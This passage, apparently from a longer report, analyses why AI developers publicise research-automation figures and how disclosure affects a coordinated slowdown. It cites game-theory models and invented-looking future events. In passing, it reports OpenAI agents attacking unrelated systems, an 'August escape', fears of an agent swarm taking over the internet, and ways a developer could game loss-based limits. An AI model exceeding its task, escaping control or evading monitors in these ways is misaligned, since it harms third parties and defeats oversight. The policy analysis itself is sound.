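Two days after OpenAI published its research figures, its finance chief used one of them to promote the company. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) cites the figure of 3.1 days of agent work alongside OpenAI's user numbers and its plans for cheaper computing. Friar repeats that people still set research priorities, but omits the research post's warning that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer wants commercial partners, as well as researchers and the public, to hear about automated research.

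Anthropic's claims also reached investors quickly. Within a week of the company's June essay, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), cited the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude and the eightfold rise in code per engineer. The analyst evidently thought these figures were relevant to Anthropic's value, but this does not prove that anyone paid more for its shares.

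Anthropic addressed investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed publicly on 26 October and amended on 2 November. According to Neely's *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (2026), Anthropic reported in the filing that its own use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. In April, the monthly value of this use overtook Anthropic's spending on staff, excluding payments in shares. The company told investors that this use compounds its pace of development. Neely notes that Anthropic does not pay list prices, and that heavy use alone is weak evidence of how much useful work the models do.

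Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI agents build and train their own successors. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This gives investors a reason to value Anthropic's lead in automating research, but also shows them how much the company depends on it.

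Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a filing like this, so they have more reason to believe it than a blog post. The threat of a lawsuit works somewhat like the penalty in Anton and Yao's model. It protects investors less when a figure is true but they misread it, for instance by assuming that 250 times as much use means a similar rise in research output.

If a company raises $50 billion and disclosure lifts its share price by 1%, the existing owners save about $0.5 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. The saving would disappear if the same disclosure helped rivals enough to reduce Anthropic's profits by a tenth of one month's revenue. Figures on total usage are unlikely to help rivals that much, because they do not show which uses of Claude speed up research.

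### Recruiting researchers

There is less evidence that developers use these claims to attract staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and managers put more weight on independence and judgement. This might attract an experienced researcher with more ideas than time but put off a new graduate. But the report is a study of how AI could change employment rather than a recruitment advertisement.

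Researchers may also prefer an employer that lets them publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, by Gans, Murray and Stern, models how firms and scientists bargain over disclosure when scientists value publication and the firm wants to protect its advantage. A firm that forbids publication may have to offer something else, such as higher pay. Liang Wenfeng's wish to attract talented people to DeepSeek fits this argument.

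Publishing papers to attract recruits can give rivals a useful method. A developer can instead announce that its agents make researchers more productive without explaining how, and offer recruits its best internal model and plenty of computing power. Someone who mainly wants to use these tools may accept secrecy more readily than someone who wants other scientists to know their work.

### Advertising the tool that does the research

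Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and both use these coding agents in their own research. When either company reports that agents have sped up its work, it also advertises a product. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that Anthropic was selling Claude as a productivity tool while warning that the same trend might require a global pause.

When Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round early in 2026, it reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion, over twice the figure at the start of the year. A 10% increase in sales would have been worth more than $250 million a year.

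Customers who do little coding spend much less. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that such users of Claude's enterprise version averaged under $75 a month. The median OpenAI researcher's $600 a day comes to about $12,000 over twenty working days. The figures come from different companies and kinds of work, but they suggest how much more a developer could earn if its customers worked the way its own researchers do.

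A developer therefore has a reason to publicise its speed-up that is unrelated to deterring rivals. The kind of figure that suits advertising is also the least useful to rivals, because most customers want to know whether their engineers will get more done and would learn little from an estimate of algorithmic progress. Customers can also test the tool on their own work, so the developer only has to interest them enough to try it.

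### Telling a partner in private

A developer can reduce the spillover by showing its evidence only to the partners it wants to win over. In the financing example, the developer keeps 40 if it proves its advance privately, but 37 if a public proof lowers its chance of winning to 57%. Even with a one in three chance that the private proof leaked and did the same damage, it would keep 39 on average.

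Confidentiality agreements can encourage sellers to reveal more. *Do NDAs Help to Sell Ideas?* studies 900 such agreements in an online market for digital start-ups and finds that sellers who required one were 24% more likely to share information about their profits. Some of the difference may arise because sellers with good results are both more willing to share them and more anxious to protect them.

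But these agreements are hard to enforce. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, explain that a court has to determine what each side knew, when it knew it and whether the buyer used the seller's information. Buyers also dislike the agreements because they could be sued over something they developed independently. In a survey Anton and Yao cite, nearly half of 243 corporations would not examine an unsolicited idea unless the inventor first waived any right to confidentiality.

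*Attracting Skeptical Buyers* models how an inventor with a very good idea may give up the right to confidentiality to attract more buyers. Inventors with weaker ideas then do the same, so the better inventor has to disclose more to stand out. A large AI company might be reluctant to sign a confidentiality agreement about a training method, since it is probably working on something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic face a further problem because their investors Microsoft and Amazon also compete with them.

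Bhattacharya and Guriev's *Knowledge Disclosure, Patents, and Optimal Organization of Research and Development* compares two ways of licensing an intermediate result to one of two competing firms. If the seller patents the result and offers it openly, both firms learn something from the description. In a private sale, only the licensee learns anything, but the seller needs a share of the licensee's later revenue so that it isn't tempted to tell the other firm too. Sellers tend to choose the private sale when the knowledge is more valuable.

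Public disclosure still makes sense when the audience is large. Anthropic can show confidential data to a few investors, but not to everyone who might buy its shares or subscribe to Claude Code. US rules also generally prevent publicly traded companies from giving important news to selected investors first, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential.

The option of disclosing an idea publicly can also strengthen an inventor's position in a private negotiation. In the private version of the model in *The Sale of Ideas*, the inventor gets paid because it could otherwise disclose part of the idea publicly and let the two firms compete for the rest. Without that threat, a firm that had heard part of the idea would have more reason to use it without paying.

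Rivals, journalists and former employees can also challenge a public claim, exposing an exaggeration that might go unnoticed in a private meeting. In the financing example, public disclosure leaves the developer with 3 less than a private proof that never leaks, so it should disclose publicly only if the additional customers, recruits and credibility are worth more than 3.

A developer can also show its evidence to an independent evaluator and let the evaluator publish a broad conclusion, as Anthropic did with METR. Customers and small investors then get an outside judgement without rivals seeing the details. An investor with billions of dollars at stake may still insist on seeing the evidence.

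## Disclosure meant to slow the whole race

A developer may also disclose its progress because it wants everyone in the race, including itself, to slow down. Classic models of patent races leave this motive out because firms in those models can lose only the prize and the money they spend. An AI developer may also fear being harmed by an accident, no matter which company causes it.

Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of winning a prize of 100 if there is no accident, but racing carries a 20% risk of one. Publishing what it knows could persuade its rival to slow down with it, which would cut the accident risk to 5% and the leader's chance of winning to 50%. If an accident only meant losing the prize, the leader would expect 48 from silence and 47.5 from publishing. If an accident also caused it 100 in other losses, it would expect 28 from silence and 42.5 from publishing. But if publishing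 helped the rival without persuading it to slow down, the leader would expect only 20, with the same losses from an accident. It should therefore publish if it sees more than about a 36% chance of persuading the rival.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its June essay, Anthropic warned that AI might become able to design its own successors before most institutions are ready, and that people could then lose control of it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic included internal figures in the essay as evidence that the problem was close.

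Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, usually on condition that rivals slow too. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

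Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that within days the heads of other large AI companies supported a slowdown.

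Anthropic also gave pacing as a reason for publishing its September figure on how much of its research Claude leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that the public needs this information while the world considers slowing AI development. The other measurements cover how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

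### Loss curves as a speed limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of his company's pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. He proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He notes that developers rarely share such data, and he wants to help find shared measures that could prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit.

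凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises Kaplan's objections. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. He would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

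His charts revealed more than a pacing proposal needed. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), they included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, the last well ahead of Anthropic's best public model. The same day, Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. A rival could infer that much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods rather than more chips, and that it should look for such methods too.

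### Warning or advertisement?

Sceptics point out that a company warning about the power of its own models is also advertising them. Salvaggio connects the claims to the AI boom and to Anthropic's share sale, in which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's regulatory proposals would bring accusations of marketing and of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

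A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu compares the June essay to the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of atomic energy that the United States made in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. It argues that only leading AI companies could afford the checks that a verified pause would require, so calling for a pause protects their position. But it accepts that a company can both sincerely fear a risk and profit from talking about it.

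The best reply to the sceptics is that Anthropic has done things an advertiser would have little reason to do. It gave outside evaluators access to its staff and data, and in November it delayed pre-training its next model. If that model would have raised Anthropic's monthly revenue of about $5.6 billion by 10%, each month of delay costs about $560 million, which is more than most companies would pay to look responsible. The delay costs less if Anthropic was short of chips anyway.

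In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because being ahead gives a company more influence over how carefully others behave but also speeds up the whole field.

Sceptics can also point out that a company that cared only about its position would want the same kind of slowdown as Amodei. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Accepting a slowdown that let rivals catch up would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity.

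### Knowing too much about a rival

Even a sincere warning can backfire. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that race to build the first AI and can go faster by being less careful. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. In this model, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

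For example, suppose two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If both can see that one leads by 0.4, a safety level above 0.4 would let the follower overtake the leader by taking bigger risks. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader can be fully careful only if it is ahead by at least 1.

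If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning only from 50% to 53%, and would face a 10% risk of disaster if it won.

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% |
| Only its own | 15% |
| Both | 30% |

An AI developer already knows roughly how capable it is, so disclosure would move it from the second row to the third. The danger doubles because when two teams find out they are close, both cut their safety levels.

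The effect of disclosure depends on the numbers assumed. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, disclosure does not change the average danger when teams consider losing as bad as a disaster. If each team instead values the other's safe success half as much as its own, disclosure lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, because a team that can see it is behind would rather let the leader finish carefully than gamble on overtaking it.

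Countries may know even less about each other than companies do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how investment in safety changes when rivals have unequal capabilities and incomplete information about those capabilities. The reversal in the example suggests why allies and enemies might respond differently to the same news. A country may let an ally finish first but take risks to stop an enemy from doing so.

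### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by keeping level with safety research.

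A firm that breaks such an agreement gains from being hard to observe. Suppose the agreement holds firms to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed, and a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model a year later. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival then speeds up, but it can go no faster than the first firm, so it never closes the gap.

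To see when such disclosure is worthwhile, suppose a year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 55%. Firms discount future profits at 40% a year, and disaster strikes at a rate of 20% a year while technology is ahead of safety research. The table gives the value of each choice in years of current profit, counted from when a secretly developed model would first go on sale.

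| Time before the rival finds out | Lead gained, in full-speed work | Value of breaking the agreement | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The agreement can last only if firms find out within ten months. Even then, each firm must expect the other to keep it, because a firm that expects its rival to race should race too.

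With the same numbers, firms will not pace if they think the annual rate of disaster is below 10%, but can pace regardless of the lag if they think it is 50% or more. A company that wants others to slow down therefore has reason to publish evidence of danger as well as of speed. If rivals believed the rate was 5%, evidence that it was 20% would make an agreement possible.

The model assumes that a hidden technology earns nothing and creates no risk until its release. But an AI system that does AI research can help its developer before release, so a firm that broke an agreement could speed up its research as well as gain a head start. Such a system could also cause an accident before release, as OpenAI's August escape showed. Both possibilities make it more important for others to know about unreleased systems, like those Kaplan's charts revealed.

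### When nobody wants to stop first

At a conference in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both indicated they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why slowing down together is so difficult. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the risk of disaster ends once both firms have stopped.

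If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go. Eventually the risk of continuing outweighs the profit from getting further ahead, so a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow.

But this limit may not be safe. Suppose another year of work raises a firm's profits by 30% through a better product and by 50% through customers taken from its rival. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and doubles about every 21 months. The firms may continue for three and a half years, until the rate reaches 80%, by which time there is a 78% chance that disaster has happened. If they always shared the market equally, they would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster.

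When firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster, because a firm that stopped would lose too much before its rival followed. Fast enough detection prevents this. But when a firm is only moderately confident that its rival would ever stop, quick detection also means it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater transparency can therefore rule out an early stop at first and allow one again only when detection is fast enough.

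### Why the models disagree

These models support different advice about disclosure partly because firms can restart in some of them but not in others. If stopping is permanent, the firm that stops first risks staying behind forever, so it may use better information to wait for its rival to stop. If firms can speed up again, each can respond to a broken promise by racing, and better information makes that threat more effective. AI developers are closer to the second case, since OpenAI resumed training after its pauses.

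Whether disclosure slows a race also depends on how close the racers are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country racing towards superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth nothing, and two evenly matched countries would each have a 50% chance of winning if both paused. If one would be certain to win by racing while the other paused, it should join the pause only if it considers a catastrophe more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. A leader so far ahead that it would win anyway should pause even if it fears a catastrophe much less. News of a narrow lead may therefore speed up the race, while news of a wide one lets the leader be careful. However, Roussel and colleagues warn that a follower may keep racing while the leader pauses.

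Whether disclosure slows a race depends most on how much the competitors fear an accident that would harm them all. A country that considers defeat as bad as a catastrophe will treat news of a rival's progress as a reason to hurry. Companies that expect to survive a rival's success have more to lose from an accident. However, people who want to make AI safe can also be especially unwilling to let someone else build it, as the OpenAI founders' fear of Google showed.

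### Telling an assessor or a government

Publication gives rivals the same information whether they intend to slow down or to catch up. An outside assessor can examine a developer's unreleased models and announce only whether the developer is keeping to an agreed limit, so rivals would not learn how it trains its models. In the pacing example above, this could cut the time before a rival discovers a violation from a year to three months, which would reduce the value of breaking the agreement from 3.5 to 2.75.

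An assessor can also report how careful a developer is without revealing how capable it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, firms become reckless when they learn that a rival is close. Proof that the rival is still taking full precautions would give them less reason to cut their own.

A limit based on loss would be hard to enforce through publication alone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a company that trains a capable model never to use the letter Z. By the usual measure, the model's loss would be infinite, so it would appear far from any limit. To catch subtler tricks, auditors may have to read the training data and algorithms, which a developer could not publish without helping every competitor.

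The same secrecy creates another danger. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown without using them. If those methods leaked, or if the company broke the agreement, progress could suddenly catch up with its trend from before the slowdown. An assessor that knows several companies' methods would also be a valuable target for theft.

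Governments can require every developer to accept such checks, and can permit coordination that competition law might otherwise forbid. Amodei thinks some forms of pacing will need this help. But a government that learns privately that a developer has a large lead might want to extend that lead, particularly if it fears another country more than an accident.

An assessor also has to keep monitoring a company, because a single report cannot show what the company does next. METR's assessment showed how fast Anthropic was moving in October. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to monitor it continuously. Until other developers accept embedded evaluators too, rivals may be able to see that Anthropic has slowed down, but Anthropic will have no comparable way to tell whether they have.
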